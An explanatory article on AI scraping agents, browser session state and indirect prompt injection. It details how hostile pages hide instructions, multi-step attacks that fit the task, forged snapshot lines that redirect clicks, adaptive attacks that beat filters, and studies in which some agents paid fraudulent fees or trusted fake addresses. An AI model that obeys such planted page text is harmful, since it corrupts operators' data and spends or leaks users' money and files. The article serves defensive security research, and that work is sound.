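# Scraping with AI agents: hostile pages and disposable browser sessions

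## What does a scraping agent read, and what does its browser remember?

Web scraping is the automatic collection of data from web pages. Price-comparison sites depend on it, as do many market researchers and academic projects. For most of the history of web scraping, developers have written a short program for each site. Now that language models can operate a browser, the job can also be done by a scraping agent, a program in which a language model decides which pages to open and what data to take from them.

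A scraping agent reads pages that strangers wrote, and some of them may include text that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A common precaution is to run each job in a disposable browser session, which starts with no cookies, logins or stored data and which the operator's software destroys afterwards. How much this helps depends on what the model reads and which parts of the system keep data from a page after it closes.

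### Fixed scrapers and scraping agents

A fixed scraper does only what its code specifies. The developer looks at a shop's HTML (the markup language of web pages), sees that the price is always in an element with a certain name, and writes a selector, a short pattern that picks out that element. BeautifulSoup and Scrapy, two widely used Python tools, work this way. If the shop renames the element, the scraper returns nothing or the wrong number until someone fixes the selector. But a sentence on the page can't give the program a new task, because no part of the program interprets sentences.

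To use a scraping agent, the developer writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the model finds the requested data by reading the page. This works even when a site is redesigned or a page shows nothing useful until someone clicks. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared two agents, Claude and Simular.ai, with BeautifulSoup scripts that a language model had drafted for the user, on 35 websites. On simple static pages, the scripts returned complete and correct data in 93% of runs, and both agents did so in every run. On static pages with a more tangled structure, the scripts succeeded in 80% of runs, Claude in 57% and Simular.ai in 100%. Behind a simple login, the scripts could not do the task at all in this set-up, while Claude succeeded in 20% of runs and Simular.ai in 63%. These figures are rough, since they come from a few sites per category and three trials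 each, and the Claude model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. Bhardwaj and colleagues call agents overkill for static sites.

Suppose an agent visits 200 product pages every night, spread over many shops, and writes the product, price and stock from each page to a table. The pages are public, so the agent needs no login. An agent makes sense here because one instruction covers every shop, whereas a developer would have to write selectors for each shop and repair them after each redesign. A run is one night's pass through the list, from instruction to finished table.

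### How the agent works through a page

*GapLeak* (2026) describes a cycle of observing, planning and acting that all web agents share. A scraping job adds a recording step. On one shop page, the cycle goes as follows.

1. Observing: the harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, captures the page from the browser and turns it into text or an image.
2. Choosing: the harness sends the model this observation together with the operator's instruction and some record of earlier steps. The model replies with an action, such as a click on element 12.
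3. Acting: the harness carries out the click through an automation framework such as Playwright, which lets a program drive a browser. The page changes.
4. Recording: the harness adds the observation and the action to its record. Once the model has found the price and the stock, the harness also writes a row to the table.

The agent then repeats the cycle on the same page or the next. A shop may take one pass, or several if a banner covers the page or the price appears only after the agent selects a size.

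Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, put the choosing step into a formula. At step t the agent picks its action aₜ according to

π(aₜ | I, oₜ, (o₀, a₀), …, (oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)),

where π is the language model, I the prompt with the task instruction, oₜ the current observation, and the pairs are the earlier observations and actions. Everything to the right of the bar makes up the context window, the text that the model has before it when it chooses. The operator wrote I. The authors of web pages wrote most of what is in the observations. The notation separates the two neatly, but the model receives them as one long input, and whether it treats them differently is a matter of its training.

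### The forms in which a page reaches the model

Raw HTML is the fullest version of the page. It keeps link addresses, hidden form fields, developers' comments and the nesting of elements, and lacks only the look of the finished page. Its drawback is length. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form with a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes over 100 lines of HTML.

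Extracted text is what remains after a program has cut the HTML down. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) lists the usual methods. Some programs delete scripts and other technical tags, and others score each element against the task and pass on only the best matches. The words mostly survive, but each program loses different things, and the losses can matter when collecting prices. If a shop shows an old price with a line through it next to the new one, the plain text may contain both prices but not the line.

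An accessibility snapshot comes from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It gives each element's role, name and state, usually with a reference number that the model can use in its reply. Vardanyan's weight field shrinks to a few lines in this form. The snapshot leaves out decoration and layout, along with some elements that affect what the browser does. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a hidden form field is absent from the tree although the browser submits it with the form. Whether the snapshot includes link addresses depends on the implementation. *Region4Web* (2026), for example, restores an address from the underlying page only where a link or image has no name.

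A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, including the line through an old price and text inside pictures. It leaves out link addresses, invisible text and anything outside the captured area. Small targets are also a problem. Vardanyan reports that models often miss the day cells of a calendar, which are about 24 pixels wide.

Developers used to choose between these forms on cost, which still matters a lot. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a browser, one step took an average of 56,653 input tokens (word fragments) with HTML, 6,720 with an accessibility snapshot, and 7,446 with a snapshot and a screenshot. But the strongest models did better with HTML. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting completed 73.3% of tasks with HTML and 55.8% with snapshots, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% with HTML and 46.4% with snapshots.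 Most of the gain came from filtering and sorting lists and from reading charts, so it may not carry over to finding a price. Where it does, developers using better models have a reason to give them HTML, even though it contains the most text that human visitors never see.

None of the common forms reliably identifies who wrote each part of a page. A shop page contains material from many sources. Iqbal cites figures showing that third parties such as advertisers and analytics firms appear on 92% of pages, and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. In a snapshot, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both lines of text. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small shop page where the price, a customer's review and the last digits of a saved card appear as three adjacent lines in nearly the same format.

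### What the browser stores

While the model reads, the browser saves data to use on later visits. A shop's server and scripts write this data, called the browser state, and the model never sees most of it. MDN's *Clear-Site-Data* describes a command that a site can use to tell a browser to delete the site's data, and it covers the cache, cookies and various kinds of storage. The remaining rows below are records that the browser keeps for its user.

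| Kind of browser state | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Cookies | Small values that a site sets and the browser sends back with later requests, for instance to keep a visitor logged in |
| Local storage | Settings and other data that a site's scripts save for future visits |
| Session storage | The same, but only for one tab and only until it closes |
| IndexedDB | A database inside the browser for larger amounts of a site's data |
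| Cache | Copies of downloaded files, which save the browser from fetching them again |
| Service workers | Scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle its network requests, for instance so that its pages work offline |
| Permissions | The user's decisions on which sites may use the camera, the location or notifications |
| History | The addresses of visited pages, for the back button and for suggestions |
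| Saved form data | Names, addresses, card details and passwords that the browser can fill in |

A browser profile is the stored collection of all this that a browser loads when it starts. On a computer it is simply a folder, as Chromium's *User Data Directory* explains for the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. A running browser can also hold several browser contexts, separate sets of state that work like private windows. (The name has nothing to do with the model's context window.)

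A persistent session loads state from earlier sessions or saves it for later ones. This is useful for the price agent because a shop set to show prices in euros on Monday will probably still do so on Tuesday. Some operators may have a persistent session without having chosen it, because Playwright's server for language models keeps logins and cookies between sessions unless the operator asks for an isolated one. By default, the command-line tool described in Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard* instead loses cookies and storage when the browser closes.

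### Origins, and why the agent is outside the rule

All this state sits in one browser, which uses origins to stop one site from reading another site's state. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a web address. Two product pages on one shop's site normally share all three. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of the site have different origins because "https" and "http" are different schemes. Adding "www" to the front of a host name also changes the origin, because it makes a different host.

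Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. The policy has wide gaps by design. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that a page may display images from other origins, run their scripts and send form data to them, but generally may not read their content. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* describes how a request from one site to another can carry the user's login cookie for the second site, so that the reply contains the user's private data. Without the policy, a malicious page could fetch someone's mail and read it.

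The same-origin policy lets a script on page k read data from page s only if both pages have the same origin, a check that *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes as o(k) = o(s). The browser applies this check to scripts but leaves users free to copy a number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent moves data in the same way. It reads one page, keeps the text in its record of the run, and later types some of that text into another page, which looks to the browser like a user typing. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) and six models, and found that unauthorised transfers between origins occurred regularly. Some happened without an attacker. For example, an agent that summarises everything visible on a page will include the content of a frame from another site, and may then write the summary into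 a box on the first site.

Wang and colleagues propose a version of the policy for agents in which the user must approve each transfer between origins. Zverev and colleagues object that many legitimate tasks consist of such transfers. The price agent's whole purpose is to copy text from many origins into one table, and it runs at night, when nobody is there to approve anything. Zverev and colleagues also object that origins are too coarse, because a shop serves its own prices and its customers' reviews from the same one. The browser's records further obscure who wrote what. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, mainly because a script from elsewhere had written them into the site's own document.

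### Three places where a page can leave something behind

When the price agent leaves a shop's site, the page closes, but its content may remain in the browser state, the context window or the agent memory. Different software controls each, and clearing one does not clear the others.

The browser state holds what the shop's server and scripts saved: a cookie, cached files, and perhaps a service worker. It lasts until someone deletes the profile or, if the browser context existed only in memory, closes that context.

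The context window holds text from the page itself. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the relevant record at every step, and developers have good reason to include old pages in it. Enomoto and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.1 the previous nine observations raised its success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%, but also raised the input from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens per step. (Sending only the changes between observations gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens.) The harness cannot keep every page, because at 6,720 tokens each, the 200 pages would total about 1.3 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. It has to drop old pages, replace them with summaries or start the model afresh periodically. Until it does, text from the third shop may still be in the context window when the model reads the thirtieth shop's page.

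Agent memory consists of notes, summaries or files that the agent software keeps outside the browser and gives to the model in later steps or runs. A memory file lasts until someone deletes it. For example, the price agent might keep a file of hints, one of which says that a certain shop shows its stock only after the visitor chooses a colour. The model writes this hint after reading the shop's page, then reads it in the next day's run before visiting the page again. The price table can also serve as agent memory if the harness shows the model yesterday's rows to help it notice odd changes.

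If the operator closes the browser after shop 40 and opens a clean one for shop 41, the cookies from shop 40 are gone, but its text may still be in the context window. Starting the model afresh while keeping the browser profile removes the text but leaves the cookies. Neither step deletes the file of hints.

A disposable session is a browser session that starts without earlier browser state. When the session ends, the software destroys the session's state, but this does not clear the agent's context window or memory.

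## How can a web page redirect an agent that reads it?

Indirect prompt injection works because the operator's instruction and the text of the shop pages reach the model as one long input.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the attack and named it "indirect prompt injection". Until then, researchers had mostly studied users who typed hostile prompts into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues showed that a person with no access to the chatbot can achieve the same effect by leaving text where the chatbot will read it. One target was the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them.

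### From page text to action

Suppose a seller's product description includes an instruction for AI agents to record a rival's product as out of stock. The price agent then goes through its usual cycle.

1. The harness captures the page, and the seller's sentence becomes part of the observation.
2. The harness sends the observation to the model along with the operator's instruction.
3. The model chooses an action. If it takes the sentence for part of its job, it writes "out of stock" in the rival's row.
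4. The harness carries out the action. Nothing in the action itself shows whose instruction the model followed.
5. The harness adds the page and the action to its record, so the model may see the sentence again at later steps.

Every step except the third works as the developer intended. To help the model with that step, developers put markers around the page's text and train models to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are only more text in the same input, and the model follows them because of its training, which can fail. Conventional software, by contrast, keeps code and data apart by fixed rules.

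Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the attack as a formula. Let I be the instruction, D_T the trusted data that the agent's own tools produce, D_U the untrusted data that comes from strangers, and D_A the attacker's addition to it. The sign ‖ means that one text contains or continues with the other. The attack succeeds when

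LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

The left side shows the real situation, where the attacker's text is inside a web page. The right side shows the same text as part of the operator's instruction. If the model's output is nearly the same in both cases, the attacker has in effect gained the operator's authority.

The planted text can be short. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. Short text can also send the model to a second page with longer instructions, which helps an attacker who can write only in a review box.

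### Who can plant the text

Zverev and colleagues distinguish between attackers who run the whole website, those who post on an honest site as users, and those who control an embedded frame such as an advertisement. Each position lets the attacker do different things. On a shopping site, the owner can put text anywhere, including in scripts and in parts of the page that visitors don't see. A reviewer can normally supply only words and pictures. The same-origin policy keeps scripts in an advertiser's frame away from the shop's page, but the advertiser's words still reach the model if the harness includes the frame in its snapshot.

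Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, add marketplace sellers, whose listings appear on a site that someone else runs. They call attacks through honest sites "cross-site prompting", after cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's code runs on an honest site's pages. Many sites defend against cross-site scripting by removing code from what users post, but that doesn't stop a hostile review in plain English, which contains no code.

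Most known injection text comes from the sites' own operators. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a public web crawl for typical injection phrases and sorted the confirmed cases by who had introduced them. Site operators accounted for 80.6% of cases, third-party content such as job advertisements and marketplace listings for 17.6%, and users' comments for 1.8%. These shares understate how widespread users' injections are, because one operator can repeat a text on thousands of pages. Users' injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected sites, or 28%. The search could find only text that resembled phrases known from earlier attacks.

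Some site operators try to redirect agents for defensive reasons. Khodayari and colleagues found many texts meant to stop automated reuse of a site's content or to make a scraper's output useless. A shop that dislikes price comparison has a reason to try this on a price-comparison agent, even if it has no interest in stealing anything.

### Where the text sits, and which observations contain it

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified the delivery methods it had seen on real pages. Some attackers used several at once. One page advertising supposedly military sunglasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code.

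Visual concealment uses a page's styling to hide text from people. The text may have a font size of zero, match the background colour, be fully transparent or sit far outside the screen. The style setting "display: none" removes it from the visible page. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for phishing pages, uses the term "perceptual asymmetry" for the result, in which the model reads words that a human visitor cannot see.

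Other attackers put the text in the markup, for instance in a comment or an attribute (a named property of an HTML element). A script can also assemble the text after the page has loaded, sometimes after a delay so that a security scanner finishes first. In one case the script drew the words on a canvas, an area of the page that holds pixels instead of text elements. Unit 42 also lists text placed after the # sign in a web address, which reaches the model if the harness passes it the address. Finally, the attacker can write the instruction as visible text, perhaps in a footer that few people read.

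What the model gets depends on the form of observation. The table gives the usual outcome for the four common forms, though implementations differ.

| Where the attacker puts the text | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the captured area |
| Background-coloured, transparent or off-screen text | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
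| Text under "display: none" | Yes | Often | No | No |
| An image's alternative text | Yes | Depends on the extractor | Yes | No |
| Comments and custom data attributes | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Text elements that a script adds later | If the capture comes afterwards | If the capture comes afterwards | If the capture comes afterwards | Only if visible |
| Words drawn on a canvas | Only as code in the script | No | Usually not | If visible |

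Screenshots exclude most hidden text but still show a hostile review. Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages that contained real injections, and the models obeyed the injections more often in plain text than in a format that kept the page's structure. An extractor that converts a page to plain text may delete the comments, but it also deletes the signs that a sentence came from a hidden block.

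About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page. None of the four forms includes headers, so a price agent that works through a browser would normally not see this text. It mainly endangers tools that pass the server's whole response to a model.

The two surveys differ on how much of the injected text is hidden. Visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's detections, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of injections in places that browsers never display, and only 5.1% of those inside HTML elements were visible when they checked. The results probably differ because Unit 42 counted detections in its own security data, while Khodayari and colleagues searched for fixed phrases, including in headers. Either way, an operator who looks at a page and sees nothing odd still knows little about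 what the agent will read.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of these differences on Saxton's home multi-agent system. In September 2026 he published a fake council page about bin collections, which listed a price of £52 a year, and added six instructions for AI readers. He put them in an HTML comment, a block hidden with `display: none`, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text, a one-pixel element, and a visible note. The instructions included running a command, emailing his configuration files to an outside address, and telling him that the service was free.

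Text extraction dropped the instructions in the comment and the alternative text. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days. An accessibility tree, by contrast, normally includes alternative text but leaves out blocks under "display: none".

Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent. This is good evidence that a current system can recognise plain requests of this kind. However, he tested only one page with one set of wordings, and only the instruction about the price had much to do with bins. Saxton calls such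 a refusal "a behaviour, not a control" and does not rely on the outcome.

### Instructions that fit the task

An attacker can make a malicious request less conspicuous by presenting it as part of the user's task, instead of telling the agent to drop the task and email some files. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions and then finish the user's task. The user gets the expected result, so they have less reason to look at the log.

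The attacker plants up to three texts on the pages the agent visits. The text on the starting page looks like a navigation hint and contains no harmful request. On a later page, the agent reads that the workflow requires an additional step. In the last text, the attacker instructs the agent to carry out the action the attacker wants and then return to its task. A language model writes the texts in advance, using details from each page and the tone of a system message.

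Liu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated websites with the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. On long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 47.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the best older attack. On medium-length tasks, the figures were 23.8% and 7.9%. A further test with folders of files suggested a reason. The deeper the agent had gone, the more likely it was to keep following its current path, and the worse it became at recognizing a correct path.

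These numbers come from a setting that favoured the attacker, who knew the site's layout and needed only simplified actions to reach the goal. However, a shop's owner also knows its layout. This kind of attack is particularly difficult for the price agent because real shops also require steps before showing a price, such as choosing a size, and a false demand for one more step looks much like a real one.

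Reminders to ignore outside instructions helped only partly. In one set of long tasks, three kinds of reminder reduced completed attacks from 66.7% of single attempts to between 12.5% and 29.2%, but in more than 90% of attempts the agent still followed the planted text for at least one step. A stricter defence checked every segment of each page and removed the suspicious ones. It reduced completed attacks to 4.2%, but the agent finished the user's task in 58.3% of attempts instead of 75%. In the test with files, the same defence stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every user task.

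### False data with no instruction in it

An attacker can do without instructions altogether. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent keeps to the operator's task but works from forged data. In their notation, the attack succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

The instruction I does not change, but the agent now treats the attacker's text as trusted data, meaning information supplied by its own tools.

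The paper's example for web agents uses the reference numbers that identify elements in a page snapshot. A reviewer writes text that resembles a snapshot line for a "read more" button but gives it the number of the page's real "buy" button. While summarising the reviews, the model outputs a command to click that number. The harness looks up the number and clicks the "buy" button, which purchases the product. The forged line does not need to match the snapshot format exactly, because the model interprets punctuation loosely and accepts text that an ordinary parser would reject.

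Choi and colleagues carried out this attack against the agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for approval, but its message didn't name the element it was about to click. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that a reviewer can't guess. Random identifiers are an easy fix for forged buttons, but they do less to protect other trusted details, such as the name of a comment's author, which an attacker can forge without guessing anything.

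The simplest false information to give the price agent is a wrong price. A shop can always publish one, as it could for a fixed scraper. With an agent, a reviewer or an advertiser may be able to do it too, by writing a sentence about a new price that the model uses instead of the shop's own figure. Villa and Tan put fake reviews outside the scope of their defence, which limits an agent to the parts of a page that its task requires. An agent that compares reviews has to read them, and the site's moderators must deal with false ones.

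It is unclear how often models believe false claims in the text they read. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) says that current defences look for instructions, so they mostly miss false claims. It also cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attackers tried twelve successive versions of an attack that changed values on web pages. All twelve failed because the agent could compare the pages with local files that held different values. The attackers succeeded only when they left the data correct and added an urgent compliance warning that changed how the agent interpreted the data.

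The price agent has less to check a page against. If its harness gives it yesterday's rows, it can notice that a price has halved, but prices sometimes halve, and the operator runs the agent to record such changes. A second source for the same product would be a better check, where one exists.

### What filters and training achieve

To make a model less likely to obey page text, developers commonly write better prompts, train the model on examples of attacks, or put a separate filter in front of it. All of these work against many known attacks. A technique called spotlighting marks page text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that in the original evaluation of spotlighting, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%.

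Such results usually come from tests on a fixed collection of attack texts, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers of this kind. Some of the defences were designed to stop users from getting forbidden answers out of a model, and the rest to stop prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program proposed texts, scored how close each came to success and varied the better ones further. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 human participants.

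Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time. Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on a standard test, but it let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters missed over 90% of the attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

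The filters failed partly because an effective attack doesn't have to look like one. One successful example resembled a dull note about company policy, which said that a certain file had to be deleted whenever a meeting was rescheduled. A filter sensitive enough to stop it would also stop many harmless notes. Honest pages also address AI readers. Unit 42's own article opens with a request that agents treat its examples as educational, and Saxton found a supplier's documentation that contained an instruction for AI readers to fetch an index file first. The wording alone is often not enough to determine whether an instruction is hostile.

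Training has a related limit, because it teaches a model to resist the kinds of text that its developers thought of, and these may not include forged data. Choi and colleagues found that strong agent defences cut the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to between 0% and 0.7%, while forged data still succeeded in up to 50% of cases. Even a checker that tests whether each action serves the user's task may approve a click on a forged button that appears to load more reviews, because the user wanted to read them.

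The adaptive results describe a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the attacks on filters, also gave them the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A shop owner who pastes a stock phrase into a footer has neither, and filters will catch many such attempts. Nasr and colleagues call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defence. But the price agent comes back every night, so a patient shop owner can try a new wording each time and check the server's logs to see whether the agent opened a planted link.

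A low success rate for known attacks therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and some designers plan for attacks that succeed. Zverev and colleagues assume that once a model has read untrusted text, the attacker chooses its reply, and they rely on the harness to block harmful actions. Saxton uses a simpler rule, enforced by a program outside the model. After any part of his system has read a web page, it may not write, send or execute anything for the rest of that run. The price agent would need a looser rule, because it has to write a row to its table after every page.

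## How common are hostile pages, and how often do agents obey them?

The danger to the price agent depends on how many of its pages carry injected instructions and how often its model obeys them. Researchers study the first by searching large collections of web pages, and the second by giving hostile pages to models.

### Searches of the public web

Two large searches used Common Crawl, a free archive that adds a snapshot of billions of web pages every month. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They got 27,860 matches, many from tutorials and articles that only quote such phrases. After checking the matches, partly in groups, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

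That is about eight pages per million. An agent that opened 200 random pages from the archive every night would come across one roughly every 20 months. An agent that works through a browser would come across them less often, because it normally doesn't see the injections in HTTP headers.

But the price agent returns to the same shops every night rather than visiting a random sample of pages, so if one shop carries an injection, the agent will probably read it repeatedly. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on lower-ranked ones, but shopping was among the topics with raised rates even on popular sites. Many injections last, and 65.8% of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier already contained one. Others disappear quickly. About a third of the injections in HTML elements had gone by January 2026, for example because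 a listing had expired.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. Its researchers scanned several monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. They too began with known phrases, then used the company's Gemini model to judge whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and reviewed the results by hand. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands. Most of the injections seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

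Security companies have also collected cases, but without saying how many pages they checked. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks described twelve cases from data that its security systems gather. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four trigger phrases. These collections show what attackers try, but an operator can't use them to estimate how common the attacks are. One site with a hidden request to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both, so adding the reports together would count it twice.

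### What the injected text asks for

Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues sorted their findings by purpose, but the categories below match only roughly. The first column of figures also includes 3,312 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found through Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. One injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Khodayari and colleagues: injections (hosts) | Unit 42: share of detections |
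|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or corrupted output | 8,469 (1,840) | 28.6% |
| Stopping AI systems from reading or reusing content | 4,093 (1,795) | About 8% |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 (245) | No separate figure |
| Promotion in search results, summaries or reviews | 1,521 (139) | About 8%, search results only |
| Unauthorised payments | No separate category | About 6% |
| Theft of data | 13 (10) | No separate figure |
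| Destructive commands | 157 (24) | 14.2% |

Pranks and deterrents are hard to tell apart. The most common text, found on 373 hosts, is an instruction to return random numbers instead of an answer. Whoever wrote it may be joking or may want to spoil a scraper's data. Either way, if the price agent obeys, its table will have wrong rows. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that crawlers and scrapers are the main targets of injections on the web.

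Other site owners try to expose an AI visitor by asking it to include a certain word in its reply or to contact an outside address. Google found one site that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which could stall an agent that has no time limit.

Search manipulation has a commercial motive. The site owner asks the model to praise a business, cite a page as authoritative or send users to a particular site. These requests have the most effect on AI systems that answer questions or recommend products. A price agent that only fills in a table has fewer ways to comply, although a planted recommendation could still end up in a notes column.

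Attempts at theft are much rarer. Google also found only a few, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. Sewani describes a page written to get a secret API key, a code that gives access to an online service, from AI readers. Unit 42 found pages written to make an agent donate money, take out a subscription or buy running shoes.

Destructive commands typically tell the agent to delete files or a database, which works only if the agent has tools that can delete them. They make up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections but about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. One likely reason is that a security company's data contain more pages that already looked dangerous on other grounds.

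Researchers disagree somewhat about how organised these injections are. Sewani takes the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. People copying the same joke from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), which compares the reports by Google and Forcepoint, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

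### What the searches miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it contains little from the large social networks. It must also lack online shops that disallow crawling, which may be the ones most likely to plant text meant to thwart scrapers.

A site can also show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Common Crawl's crawler and an operator checking the page in an ordinary browser would then both receive the harmless version. Nobody knows how common this is, because the archive contains only the versions its crawler received.

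Besides new wordings, the phrase lists miss most languages other than English, words inside pictures, and requests that sound like part of an ordinary task, as in WebTrap. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower bound and say that the number missed is unknown. The lists also skew the picture of what attackers want, because a crude joke usually contains a stock phrase and a careful thief has good reason to avoid one.

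### Tests with injections from live pages

In their summary experiment, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models randomly chosen pages with 100 different injections. Each model saw each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed models such as GPT. It was highest, at 8%, for small models that received plain text.

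Part of the advantage of structured formats over plain text comes from failed runs. The models obeyed in 1.1% of runs with raw HTML, compared with 3.9% with plain text, but 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Those runs produced no summary, so they aren't evidence that the model resisted the injection. In six runs, the model warned about the injection and then followed it.

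These runs tested only one step of an agent's work. The models had no tools, no long task and only one chance to go wrong on each page. The injections were fixed texts that could not be adjusted to the model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Zscaler, describes a test with a complete agent. Zscaler had found two live campaigns. In the first, a site posed as the documentation for a Python library. The attacker used hidden text to tell AI readers that they could resolve an error by buying a $3 licence key, and put the payment details on the page. The attacker had also filled the site with search terms so that it would come up when a developer or an agent looked for the library.

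Zscaler tested an agent that could browse and make payments in a sealed environment with no real money. The agent paid with 4 of 26 models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the largest possible exposure, but a $10 limit would not have prevented a $3 payment.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to tell AI readers to treat the fake address as the official one. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses it could trust. No model accepted the fake address when the agent also had the real site's content. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake site alone. This supports giving the price agent a second source for each product,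 at least where the operator knows the source is good.

Four of the 26 models paid, but Zscaler did not report how many times it ran each one, so the result does not show how likely a given agent is to pay when it visits the site. The same model might pay on one visit and refuse on another. The attacker's text was again fixed, and the attacker had not written it for Zscaler's agent.

Zscaler also found ten code repositories by the same attacker that link to similar sites, including the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had reported. Judging by their names, two of the repositories are a sneaker-release monitor and an image scraper, so the attacker may be trying to reach people who build scraping agents.

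### Tests with attackers who keep trying

AI developers also test their models against adaptive attackers who make many attempts. Most of the detailed figures are for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic published browser results in a post about its defences. Later figures come from its system cards, the safety documents published with new models, as reported by VentureBeat and by The Decoder in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026). Gray Swan, which appears in the table, is a security firm that runs its own injection tests.

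| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment, each counted separately | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks (The Decoder) | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
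| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test (The Decoder) | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
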